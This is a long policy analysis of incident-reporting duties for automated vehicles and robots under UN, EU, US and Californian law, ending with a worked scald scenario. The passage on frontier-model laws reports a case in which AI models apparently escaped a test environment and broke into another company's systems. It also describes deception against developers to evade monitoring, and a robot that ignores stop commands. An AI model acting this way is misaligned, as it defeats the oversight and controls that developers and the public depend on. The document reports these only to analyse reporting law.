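UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers will have to monitor and report continuously so that authorities can assess how automated vehicles perform on real roads. Under the draft, according to Sidley, a manufacturer monitors how its system operates, investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and uses the findings to update its hazard analysis. A US company, by contrast, can file its report on the cyclist and wait to see whether more information arrives.

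Reporting matters more under the UN rules because they contain few fixed tests. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its reported experience with vehicles in service, and its "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. An authority that approves a vehicle based on such an argument needs to learn quickly if events on the road contradict it.

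Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the draft duty as reporting "critical and significant occurrences". The word "occurrence" is broader than "crash". UNECE documents show that the reportable occurrences are listed in an annex to each text, and the accompanying guidance discusses several kinds that need not involve an impact:

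- **Driving outside the design conditions**, for example if a taxi designed for dry roads continues through heavy snow.
- **Performance problems** that create an unreasonable risk, such as a tendency to notice pedestrians late at dusk.
- **Maintenance and repair problems**, for example when a garage ignores the manufacturer's repair instructions.

If nobody hit anything, the US order would not require a report of any of these events.

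The guidance also includes templates for short-term and periodic reports, according to UNECE. Manufacturers will therefore report some events soon after they happen and other information at regular intervals, as they do in the United States.

#### How much the manufacturer decides

A broader reporting trigger requires the manufacturer to make more decisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal from SAE, the engineers' association, on when a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to analyse how often the problem occurs and how severe it is within the conditions the system was designed for.

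If a fleet's cars sometimes brake hard for shadows, nobody can tell from one event whether this is an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to count the events, divide by the distance driven and estimate how often another car might rear-end one of its own. If it does this well, the authority could learn of the problem before anyone is hurt, but if it sets its limit for unreasonable risk too high, the authority may hear nothing until there is a crash. This kind of judgement is much harder for an authority to check than whether a company reported an air bag deployment.

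Proposed edits to the guidance would give manufacturers even more leeway. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from one explanation so that it would not imply an obligation, according to UNECE records. Another proposal in those records would replace a description of maintenance problems that manufacturers were "expected" to report with examples of what such problems "could include". There is a reasonable case for both edits, because guidance is supposed to explain duties, not add to them. But the softer wording would help a manufacturer that wanted to avoid reporting. The guidance went to the forum's session of November 16–20, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

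#### Who receives the reports

In countries that approve vehicles before sale, crash reports usually go to the approval authority. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles provide for manufacturers to send these authorities data from vehicles in use, according to EUR-Lex.

A car may crash outside the country that approved it. If Germany approves a car and it crashes in Spain, the manufacturer's report goes to Germany. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal for sharing such reports under Regulation No. 157, an older UN rule on automated lane keeping. The authority that approved the car would have to upload the manufacturer's report, in English, to a secure shared database within 14 days of receiving it. Spain's authority could then look up the report, but a person injured in the crash could not. The US system is better for the public in this respect, since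 anyone, including an injured person or their lawyer, can download NHTSA's data.

Individual countries and states can go further. According to GlobalAutoRegs records, China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft global rules and adds more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA acknowledges that some states have duplicate or additional reporting requirements and encourages them to align these with the federal order. The federal government's wider policy is to replace the patchwork of state rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a national system that prohibits separate state and local reporting. This would spare companies from completing several forms for one crash, but also prevent states from requiring reports of events that the federal order leaves out.

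### What crash-based triggers leave out

Many events that a regulator would want to know about involve no impact. Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, concerned cars that might drive past a stopped bus. If a car does this while children are crossing but misses them, the order does not require a report. NHTSA can still investigate such events, as it did here, but it has to learn of them in another way, such as from a complaint or a news story.

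The order also excludes some injuries. If a driverless taxi brakes so hard that a passenger breaks a wrist against the seat in front, that is not a crash under the order, even if the passenger goes to hospital. The taxi did not hit another road user or any property, or cause another vehicle to do so. An incident in which a taxi blocks a fire station entrance and delays an engine is not reportable either, even if the fire is serious.

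The rule on low-damage crashes can hide a recurring fault. Suppose a software update makes taxis brake for no reason, and other cars run into the back of them at low speed. If each bump does $600 of damage and nobody is hurt, none of them is reportable, because the taxi was neither the only vehicle involved nor the one that struck the other. Yet 40 such bumps in a month would be strong evidence of a fault. NHTSA recognises that automated vehicles can contribute to crashes even when they are stationary, but says that it would still receive reports of the severe ones and that minor bumps are less likely to give it information it can act on.

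Some commenters on the renewal wanted NHTSA to collect data on near misses and the distance each fleet drives, but NHTSA refused both. It said that reporting near misses would add to the burden, and that the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can request mileage later if it opens an investigation. But without mileage, nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports, and NHTSA warns that the counts are not adjusted for distance or fleet size.

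Burden is a strong objection to requiring a two-hour report for every near miss, but a much weaker one to requiring monthly totals, which software could count automatically. Each of the 67 ADS companies that NHTSA expects to report could send one table a month with its mileage, hard stops and traffic violations. At two hours a table, this would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 per cent, to the current estimate. Companies would first need a common definition of each event, and developing one would take considerably more work than filling in the table. NHTSA could use the totals to decide what to investigate before somebody is hurt, although they could not explain any single event.

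An impact would be an even worse reporting trigger for many other robots. A care robot touches people all day as part of its work, so a rule that covered every contact would produce mostly useless reports. The rule would also miss incidents like the one in Macau, where a woman went to hospital after a humanoid robot startled her without touching anyone.

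## Reporting incidents with robots in homes, workplaces, hospitals and the air

No single authority collects reports of robot incidents away from the road. Whether anyone has to report one depends on where the robot was working and what its manufacturer sold it as. A humanoid that falls on a visitor in a kitchen comes under consumer law. In a warehouse, the same fall comes mainly under workplace law, and a robot arm in an operating theatre comes under medical-device law. Further duties can apply if the robot uses AI.

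The table lists the main duties that EU and California law attach to the product or the AI. "High-risk" is the EU AI Act's term for systems that must meet its strictest requirements. The "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

| Product or model | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, EU | Death or a serious effect on someone's health | Manufacturer | Authorities where the accident happened | Without undue delay |
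| AI that is high-risk because of its use, EU | Serious incident | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread harm |
| High-risk AI in machinery, EU | Not yet set | Probably the manufacturer | Not yet set | Rules due by August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device, EU | Breach of fundamental-rights law (injuries go through medical-device law) | Provider | Authority chosen by each country | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
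| General-purpose model with systemic risk, EU | Serious incident | Model provider | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Frontier model, California | Critical safety incident | Model developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with a 24-hour warning to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |

### Accidents with consumer products in the EU

A manufacturer that learns of a serious accident with one of its consumer products must notify the authorities in the EU country where the accident happened. This duty already applies and comes from Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the General Product Safety Regulation. The manufacturer reports through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. It must give the product's type and identification number and, if it knows them, the circumstances of the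 accident.

The injured person does not have to be the buyer, so a visitor or a neighbour's child counts. The regulation also covers products that a company supplies without selling, such as a robot on a monthly subscription. Importers and shops that hear of an accident must tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the company responsible for the product within the EU must make sure the notification goes out.

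Article 20 sets no deadline in days, and the duty begins only when the manufacturer knows about the accident. If a remote operator sees a robot fall on someone, the company knows at once. If no operator was watching and the family drives the injured person to hospital without calling the company, the duty may never begin, because households have no duty to report.

Article 20 covers occurrences "associated with" the use of a product, so an incident can be reportable without a physical impact. A fright that sent someone to hospital, like the one in Macau, could qualify if it seriously affected the person's health. The manufacturer does not have to report a near miss, such as when a parent moves a pan of hot oil before a toddler reaches it.

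Reporting would take little time because only serious harm triggers a report. By the earlier calculation, the fleet of 1,000 home robots could cause injuries at a rate of up to 46 a year. Even if all of them were serious and each report took two hours, as NHTSA estimates for a crash report, the company would spend 92 hours a year on reporting.

#### Whether the duty reaches a humanoid

A humanoid is normally both a consumer product and machinery, which has its own EU safety law. For products with their own safety law, the General Product Safety Regulation removes most of the manufacturer's general duties but keeps Article 20, which covers accident reporting. The European Commission's explanatory slides, *EU General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR)*, confirm that accident reporting applies to these products unless their own law has a provision with the same objective. The EU has yet to write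 the AI reporting rules for machinery, so the manufacturer of a home humanoid should assume that Article 20 applies.

The regulation covers any product that consumers are likely to use, even if the manufacturer intended it for someone else. It would therefore cover a cheap humanoid that hobbyists buy, even if its manufacturer labelled it a research tool, but it normally would not cover a heavy model supplied only to factories.

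### What Article 73 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act has a more detailed duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 73, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces it, the provider must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

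- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful harm to people's shared interests in several countries. A first report may be incomplete.

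A security robot that identifies faces might mistake a visitor for an intruder on June 1, 2028, move to block the way and knock the visitor down. If the visitor is hospitalized and the company learns of this the same day, it must report by June 16. If the visitor had died at once, the deadline would have been June 11. If the visitor dies on June 13, ten days have already passed since the company learned of the fall, and it is unclear which deadline applies. A cautious company would report the injury early and add the death later.

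The time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the firm guarding the building. A family using a robot at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal use. The article does not specify when the deployer's knowledge counts. If it counts here, and the guards take five days to call the manufacturer, the manufacturer has only ten days left to report.

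After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to send a software fix to its whole fleet the next morning can inform the authority first and keep a working copy of the old version for that evaluation. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days.

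Article 73 probably binds almost no one yet. Its application date was August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that define them. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as identifying faces, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

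### The Commission's draft guidance

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on September 26, 2025 and invited comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the draft remains the best indication of how it understands the article. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents (Mondaq, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*).

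Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Why-because analysis uses a similar test. The cause can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a hospital robot that delivers the wrong medicine could indirectly cause harm even if a nurse gives the medicine to the patient.

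The draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use, an exception companies could interpret very broadly. If a child hangs from a robot's arm and the robot topples over, the manufacturer may call that use unexpected, even though small children can be expected to do this. The draft does cover foreseeable misuse, so the scope of the exception will depend largely on how firmly authorities apply the word "foreseeable".

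Serious harm to health includes any condition that requires a hospital stay, and temporary impairment of part of the body. A broken wrist would therefore qualify, but a bruise normally would not. A psychological illness also counts if it prevents someone from continuing significant activities of daily life.

The test for property works less well for household objects. Damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5 per cent of the purchase price. Read literally, this would make every broken cup a serious incident, since the cup has lost all its value. Under the draft, companies should also consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which should exclude cups, but a clear minimum amount would be simpler.

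The draft requires reporting of interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. A software fault that made thousands of robots film in bedrooms might meet this test, but a single robot walking in on a guest who is changing would not.

Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. A restaurant that leases a robot from a manufacturer abroad could then have to write the report itself, without access to the logs.

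Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one AI system and one occurrence. Two hospital robots from different companies might swerve to avoid each other in a corridor and hit a patient, even though each behaved as designed. The causation test covers this case, because the patient would not have been hurt if either robot had not swerved. The objection is stronger on the question of who reports, because each company could reasonably believe that the other's robot malfunctioned, and neither might file a report. The draft is also poorly suited to harm that builds up over many occurrences, such as a shoulder that grows sore over weeks.

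### How machinery left the AI Act's direct reach

The draft guidance is already out of date on robots. It includes machinery among the products whose AI comes under Article 73, but Regulation 2026/1744 changed this in July 2026.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of its first annex, such as medical devices and toys. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU instead adds AI requirements to the laws for those products. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, calls this one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters of the move argued that applying both laws would duplicate rules and hold back innovation.

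The reporting duty is supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it in a law. These rules must reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 73 and the article on monitoring systems after sale, and must apply by August 2, 2028. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the machinery amendment also applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, which keeps some EU product law in force there, but the rest of the 2026 regulation does not.

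It is hard to predict how closely the new duty will follow Article 73. The Commission must provide a consistent level of protection, but it does not have to copy the 15-day limit. Annex III contains requirements for how manufacturers design and build machines, so a rule that a robot must be able to export the data for an incident report would fit there more easily than a rule that the company must send the report.

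The new requirements will cover only machinery whose AI is high-risk. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, this means that the AI is the regulated product itself or a safety component of it, and that an outside body must assess it before sale. A safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure would endanger people or property.

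An AI model that moves a 47-kilogram laundry robot around children should meet the half of the definition that covers systems whose failure would endanger people. The robot's maker may argue that the AI is only there for convenience. Under the preamble to the 2026 regulation, a system intended solely for convenience or automation does not perform a safety function, but this addresses only the other half of the definition. The company would still have to find out whether its robot needs an outside assessment.

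### What remains for a humanoid robot

Until August 2028, the manufacturer of a home humanoid has to report serious accidents under Article 20 of the product safety regulation, but usually has no reporting duty under the AI Act. The exception is a robot with a use that the Act itself treats as high-risk, such as recognising emotions or identifying faces. The transfer of machinery to Section B does not affect these uses.

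A companion robot that reads its owner's emotions could therefore come under Article 73 from December 2027. If it mistakes distress for enjoyment, keeps hugging the owner and breaks a rib, the provider would probably have to report the injury. If it trips over a rug and falls on the owner, Article 73 would not apply, because emotion recognition played no part in the accident. The manufacturer would still have to report the fall under Article 20.

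Article 20 applies only where the product's own law has no provision with the same objective, so the new machinery rules may replace it once they apply. It would presumably still cover accidents with causes those rules don't cover, such as a snapped bolt. A manufacturer would then need to know why the robot fell before it knew which report to send, which is a poor arrangement when speed matters. The Commission could avoid this by accepting one report for both duties.

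### What remains for a surgical robot

Medical devices stay in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly to a surgical robot whose AI is high-risk. However, Article 73 limits the manufacturer's reports to breaches of fundamental-rights law, because medical-device law already has a reporting system for injuries. If faulty software makes a robotic arm cut an artery, the manufacturer reports this only under medical-device law. If the robot's image recognition worked worse for one ethnic group across many hospitals, the manufacturer might also have to report that under Article 73.

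Medical-device law defines an incident more broadly. According to the European Commission, the definition includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and mistakes that result from a device's ergonomics. If a surgeon presses the wrong one of two identical pedals, this could be an incident under medical-device law because the design contributed to the mistake. Under the draft guidance on Article 73, a company might dismiss the same event as user error.

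Some surgical robots may stay outside the AI Act for years. The Act will apply to a model first sold before August 2, 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could buy a new unit of an unchanged model in 2030, and Article 73 would not cover it. Manufacturers often update robot software, so whether the Act covers these older models will depend largely on which updates count as significant design changes.

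### Drones and other aircraft

Drone accidents in the EU fall under aviation law. Civil aviation is in Section B, and under the draft guidance, AI built into such products is outside Article 73. The 2026 regulation also treats aviation differently from machinery. The Commission must take the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain aviation rules, but the amendment does not mention Article 73.

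The reporting gap is smaller for drones than for home robots, because aviation authorities already collect reports of events that hurt nobody and rate them by the accident that could have followed. The General Product Safety Regulation excludes some categories of aircraft, so the manufacturer of a consumer drone should check whether Article 20 applies to its model.

### The United States

American law has no reporting duty written for home humanoids. A litigator writing on Mondaq finds no coherent federal framework for them and says the existing rules were written with robot vacuums and factory arms in mind.

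Older reporting duties can apply to robot accidents. The Consumer Product Safety Commission receives reports of hazardous consumer products, and OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, receives reports of deaths and severe injuries at work. The Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration covers drones. Each agency has its own thresholds and deadlines, so a company that supplies robots for several settings needs a separate procedure for each.

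This division makes patterns harder to see. If a balance fault in one model of humanoid robot injured four people in homes and four in warehouses, neither the consumer agency nor the workplace agency would receive reports of all eight injuries. The workplace reports also come from employers, who may not know which software version the robot was running. NHTSA can spot patterns more easily because it receives reports about driverless taxis, delivery vehicles and private cars.

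If there is no public report, an injured person may have to sue to learn what happened. The litigator expects the first serious home-robot case to resemble the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with long disputes over the company's data and whether the owner misused the product.

### China's proposed standard for humanoids

In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. The Global Times account of the proposal mentions no duty to report incidents. The standard is at an early stage, so the ministry could still add one.

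The proposal's tamper-proof identifier would make such a duty easier to apply, and its clear division of responsibilities would show who should report. Users would also have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, so contact without confirmation would break the rule and could trigger a report even if nobody was hurt. But the robot would have to record the confirmation, and few people would want a company to keep such a log.

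### Laws on developers of frontier models

Some robots rely on very large AI models, and several US states now require the developers of these "frontier" models to report incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

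The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
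- The model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A robot accident would most easily fit the third kind, loss of control, because one injury is enough. However, the law does not define "loss of control". If a robot trips, its developer has not clearly lost control of the model. There is a stronger case for loss of control if a robot keeps lifting someone after repeated commands to stop.

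The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. If a developer discovers that its model could make robots crush people's hands, but nobody has been hurt, the law would usually not require a report.

#### Whether these laws reach the model inside a robot

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model small enough to run on a robot might have 5 billion parameters. To pass the threshold, it would need

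10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens

That is more than 3,000 trillion tokens, an implausible amount for a model of this size. The law will therefore usually not cover the model that moves the robot's arm.

A robot can also send pictures to a frontier model in a data centre, which plans the task while the smaller model controls the movements. SB 53 could then apply to the frontier model's developer. A robot company that only adapts the frontier model is not a frontier developer unless it used enough computing power itself to meet the law's threshold. The developer may never hear about an accident in a customer's kitchen, and this law does not require the robot company to report it to the developer. A contract between the two companies could.

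Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. They consider the definition too narrow and cite a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arguably, none of the three laws required OpenAI to report this. They add that the required reports contain little more than a date and a short summary.

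The EU's duty for large models reaches further, at least in this case. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed that incident to the AI Office. As in California, the duty falls on the provider of the large model, so a robot company that only uses the model does not have to report under it.

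California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so someone injured by a robot could file a report. They could not obtain the developer's own report under the state's public records law, because SB 53 exempts these reports. From January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

### The same fall in a home, a warehouse and a hospital

A humanoid loses its balance, falls on someone and breaks their wrist, and the person spends a night in hospital. The table shows who would probably have to report this in the EU.

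| Place and product | Now | After August 2, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, consumer humanoid | Manufacturer, without undue delay | Manufacturer, under the same duty or the new machinery rules |
| Warehouse, industrial humanoid | Employer, under national workplace law | Employer, and also the manufacturer if the AI is high-risk and caused the fall |
| Hospital, humanoid that carries linen | Hospital as employer, if the robot falls on a member of staff | The same, and also the manufacturer if the AI is high-risk and caused the fall |
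| Hospital, robot sold as a medical device | Manufacturer, under medical-device law | The same |

A fall in the home is reported only if the manufacturer finds out about it. In the warehouse, the employer will almost certainly know about the fall, but it reports to an authority that deals with working conditions, which may have no reason to compare the fall with others elsewhere. The manufacturer may also have a duty to report if it sells the model to consumers, because Article 20 covers accidents to any individual, not only those at home.

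The reporting duties for the hospital's linen robot depend heavily on what it was sold as. If it falls on a nurse, that is a workplace accident, but if it falls on a patient, workplace law may not apply, depending on the country, because the patient does not work there. Medical-device law does not apply because the robot was not sold as a medical device, and the product safety regulation probably does not apply because consumers do not use this model. So if the patient breaks a wrist, as the visitor in the kitchen did, the manufacturer may have no duty to tell any authority until the new machinery rules take effect.

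## Deciding whom to notify, compared with breach notification

A hospital patient whose wrist breaks when a linen robot falls knows about the fall, but may not know that the robot received new software the night before or that the same model fell twice last month in other hospitals. Under rules on physical accidents, such facts mostly go to authorities. Data breach law also requires companies to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high, so it is a natural starting point for a robot company deciding whom else to tell.

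### The comparison, point by point

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system has to specify which events count, what a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Breach notification law specifies all of these, as well as the deadline, when it starts to run, and which events are exempt. It also requires companies to keep a record of events they don't report externally.

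| Point | What carries over to robots | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Duties that grow with the risk to people | A clear line between a breach and no breach |
| Awareness | A clock that starts before anyone knows the cause | Time to confirm the event before acting |
| Who reports | One responsible party, which its contractors must alert | The assumption that this party can explain what happened |
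| Recipients | An authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | A list that leaves out owners of the same model |
| Deadline | A short first deadline, with details later | One figure for every kind of event |
| Content | Plain language, a contact and practical advice | News of the event itself, which an injured person already has |
| Exemptions | No outside notice for low-risk events | Encryption, since nothing makes a past injury harmless |
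| Unreported events | A written record, with reasons | Writing every entry by hand |

The trigger for notification is the hardest part of breach law to apply to robots. Breach law starts from a security failure, and the company then assesses the risk. Robot incidents range from a clumsy turn to a broken bone, with no obvious point at which notification should be required. In the fleet of 1,000 home robots, 100 undesirable runs a day come to about 36 a year for each household, and people would learn to ignore a separate letter about each one. A company can send immediate notices for a short list of events, such as an injury or an ignored stop command, and put the rest in a monthly summary.

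When a company learns that its robot has injured someone, it should prevent further injuries before it confirms the details. If the robot scalded someone, for example, the company should first stop the fleet from carrying hot drinks. By contrast, a bank that may have sent a customer someone else's statement can take a day to confirm it.

A reporting rule also has to specify whose knowledge starts the clock. If the clock starts only when a person reads the alarm, a company can gain time by reading alarms late. Starting it at every alarm would trigger about 290 reporting deadlines a day for the fleet, some 200 of them from false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to start the clock when a person sees the alarm or when the company's own deadline for looking at it passes, whichever comes first.

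The party closest to a robot accident often cannot explain it. For high-risk AI, the AI Act requires an organisation using the system to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, proposes telling the provider and the authority at the same time. Telling the provider first makes sense if only the provider can stop the other robots, but it also lets the two companies agree on a version of events before the authority hears from either. Sending one form to both recipients at once avoids this without delaying either notification.

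A safeguard that worked is the closest equivalent to the encryption exemption in breach notification. If a force limit stopped the arm before it touched anyone, the company can record the event without notifying anyone outside. Records of incidents that a company chose not to report matter more for robots than for data, because robot companies make that choice far more often. Software can fill in most entries, but whenever someone was hurt and the company did not notify an authority, a named person should write down why.

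### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

A company with a fleet knows which software each robot was running and whether other robots have done the same thing, but a person who sees only one robot at home cannot find out either of these things. This is the best reason to borrow from breach notification law, which exists because customers cannot see inside a company's computers. Companies also have much the same motive to keep quiet in both cases, and a legal duty to notify counters it.

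Delay adds harm after both robot faults and data breaches. Suppose the fleet serves 5,000 hot drinks a day and a fault causes a spill once in 20,000. The company should expect nearly four more spills over 15 days, compared with fewer than one over 72 hours. But it can prevent those spills by disabling the task remotely, without telling anyone. After a breach, often only the customer can change the password or block the card. Notifying robot owners is therefore urgent mainly when the company cannot stop the robots itself, for example because they run offline. In other cases, the notice serves to inform people and hold the company to account, and a few days' delay does less damage.

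Robot behaviour comes in degrees, while a breach is closer to yes or no, which is a good argument against using breach law's trigger for robot incidents. But once a breach has occurred, duties under breach law also depend on the degree of risk, and companies manage to apply them.

A company may also have no name or address for a bystander. Breach notification has the same problem when the data is video footage of visitors. But a person injured by a robot is usually next to it, so the robot or its remote operator can give them the company's name and an incident number on the spot. If the robot has lost power, a label can do so.

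Investigators may also need weeks to establish a cause, which makes an early explanation risky. Staged reporting deals with most of this. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that the AI Act's staged reports let an authority learn of a danger before a company finishes a long internal analysis. The company still has to avoid guessing in the first report. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form asks for the likely cause and leaves the definitive one to the final report, but "not yet known" should also be an acceptable answer at first.

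The last objection affects what the notice should say more than whether to send it. Someone who was burned already knows that, but needs to be told the cause, if the company knows it, and about any earlier events of the same kind. Breach law is a good model for timing and internal records, but a poor one for deciding which events require notice and what to tell the injured person.

### Five questions, in order

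A company can decide whom to notify by asking:

1. Who was harmed or endangered?
2. Who can still prevent harm?
3. Who holds evidence that could disappear?
4. Who has a legal right to know?
5. Would the notice itself expose someone?

Legal deadlines are urgent too, but the legal question comes fourth because medical help, prevention and evidence cannot wait for a lawyer. The fifth question usually affects how the company words or sends a notice, and seldom whether it sends one. For example, a robot might knock over a guest who is hiding from a violent former partner. If that partner still has access to the household's robot account, a message naming the guest could reveal where they are. The company should phone the guest and leave the guest's name out of any message in the app.

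The table applies the questions to eight possible recipients.

| Recipient | When to notify | What to send | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | At once after any harm | What happened and which tasks to avoid | The visitor's medical details |
| Affected person | At once, then as facts emerge | Known facts, earlier similar events, recordings, a contact | Other households' identities |
| Manufacturer, if separate | The same day | Serial number, software version, logs | Names and faces |
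| Model supplier | The same day, if the model may have contributed | Model version, inputs and outputs | Identifiable images, where outlines will do |
| Owners of the same model | When they can avoid a danger, or lose a function | The task to avoid and for how long | Anything about the household involved |
| Insurer | As the policy requires | The facts needed for the claim | Footage the claim does not depend on |
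| Authority | As the law requires, and after a serious near miss | A staged report | Personal data it does not need |
| Public | When the company cannot reach everyone at risk | The danger, the number of events and the amount of use | Names, and details that would help an attacker |

People who were endangered but not hurt are easy to overlook, and some of them do not know they were in danger. For example, a guest may have been asleep when a robot swung a heavy pot just above their head. If the danger was serious, the guest should hear about it even though there is nothing left for them to do, because they may want to decide whether to stay in that house again.

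An insurer has a legitimate interest in the facts, but it also wants to pay less, so the company should not wait for the insurer's approval before telling the visitor what happened.

Sharing evidence with a model supplier may become simpler. The Council of the EU supports a provision clarifying that data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it. Data-protection law might then not cover readings from a robot's joints or outlines of people once the supplier has them, but it would still cover images of a visitor's face.

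The public rarely needs the full account of an incident. Frase and Dixon suggest giving the public summaries and trends, and giving regulators and auditors the analysis of individual incidents, because some reports reveal private details or weaknesses that others could exploit. A company can still inform both groups, as Bastians and Herbosch describe OpenAI doing after the Hugging Face incident.

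#### Who can use the EU's accident portal

Publication matters partly because official channels limit who can file and read reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) reserve the EU's accident portal for companies connected with the product, so an injured visitor cannot file a report there. Companies see only their own notices, and each national authority sees only those sent to its country. An authority that finds a serious risk must alert the others through a separate system.

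The online marketplace that sold the robot must also report any accident it learns of from a visitor that caused a serious risk or actual damage to a consumer's health or safety. That wording appears to cover milder injuries than the manufacturer's duty does.

### A scald and a misdirected video

Suppose the company makes and runs its robots but buys the large model that plans their tasks. At 6:10 p.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, one of its robots in an EU home pours hot tea over a visitor's forearm. A remote operator has been connected for five minutes. The recorder uploads a 14-second video to the company, but a software error also sends a copy to another customer's app. The visitor spends the night in hospital.

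#### The first hour

The operator tells the people in the room to hold the scalded arm under cool running water and calls an ambulance. The operator then stops steering, gives the visitor the company's name and an incident number, and says there is a recording. A supervisor takes over contact with the family because the operator may have caused the scald. Before watching the video, the operator writes down what they saw and did.

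The company disables hot drinks on all 1,000 robots and tells their owners why. It blocks software updates on the robot involved and saves the last few hours of its full recording, since 14 seconds of recording may not show who filled the cup or when the operator took control.

#### The first 72 hours

On Tuesday the company informs the model supplier and reports the accident through the EU portal. The European Commission says serious effects on health can be temporary, so the company can't leave out the scald just because it will heal.

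The same morning, the other customer complains about a stranger's video. The company confirms the error at 11 a.m., which starts a second reporting period. Its data-breach notice is due by 11 a.m. on Friday, a little under 89 hours after the scald. The company should treat the risk as high and tell the visitor too, because the video shows an identifiable person in pain and the other family may live nearby.

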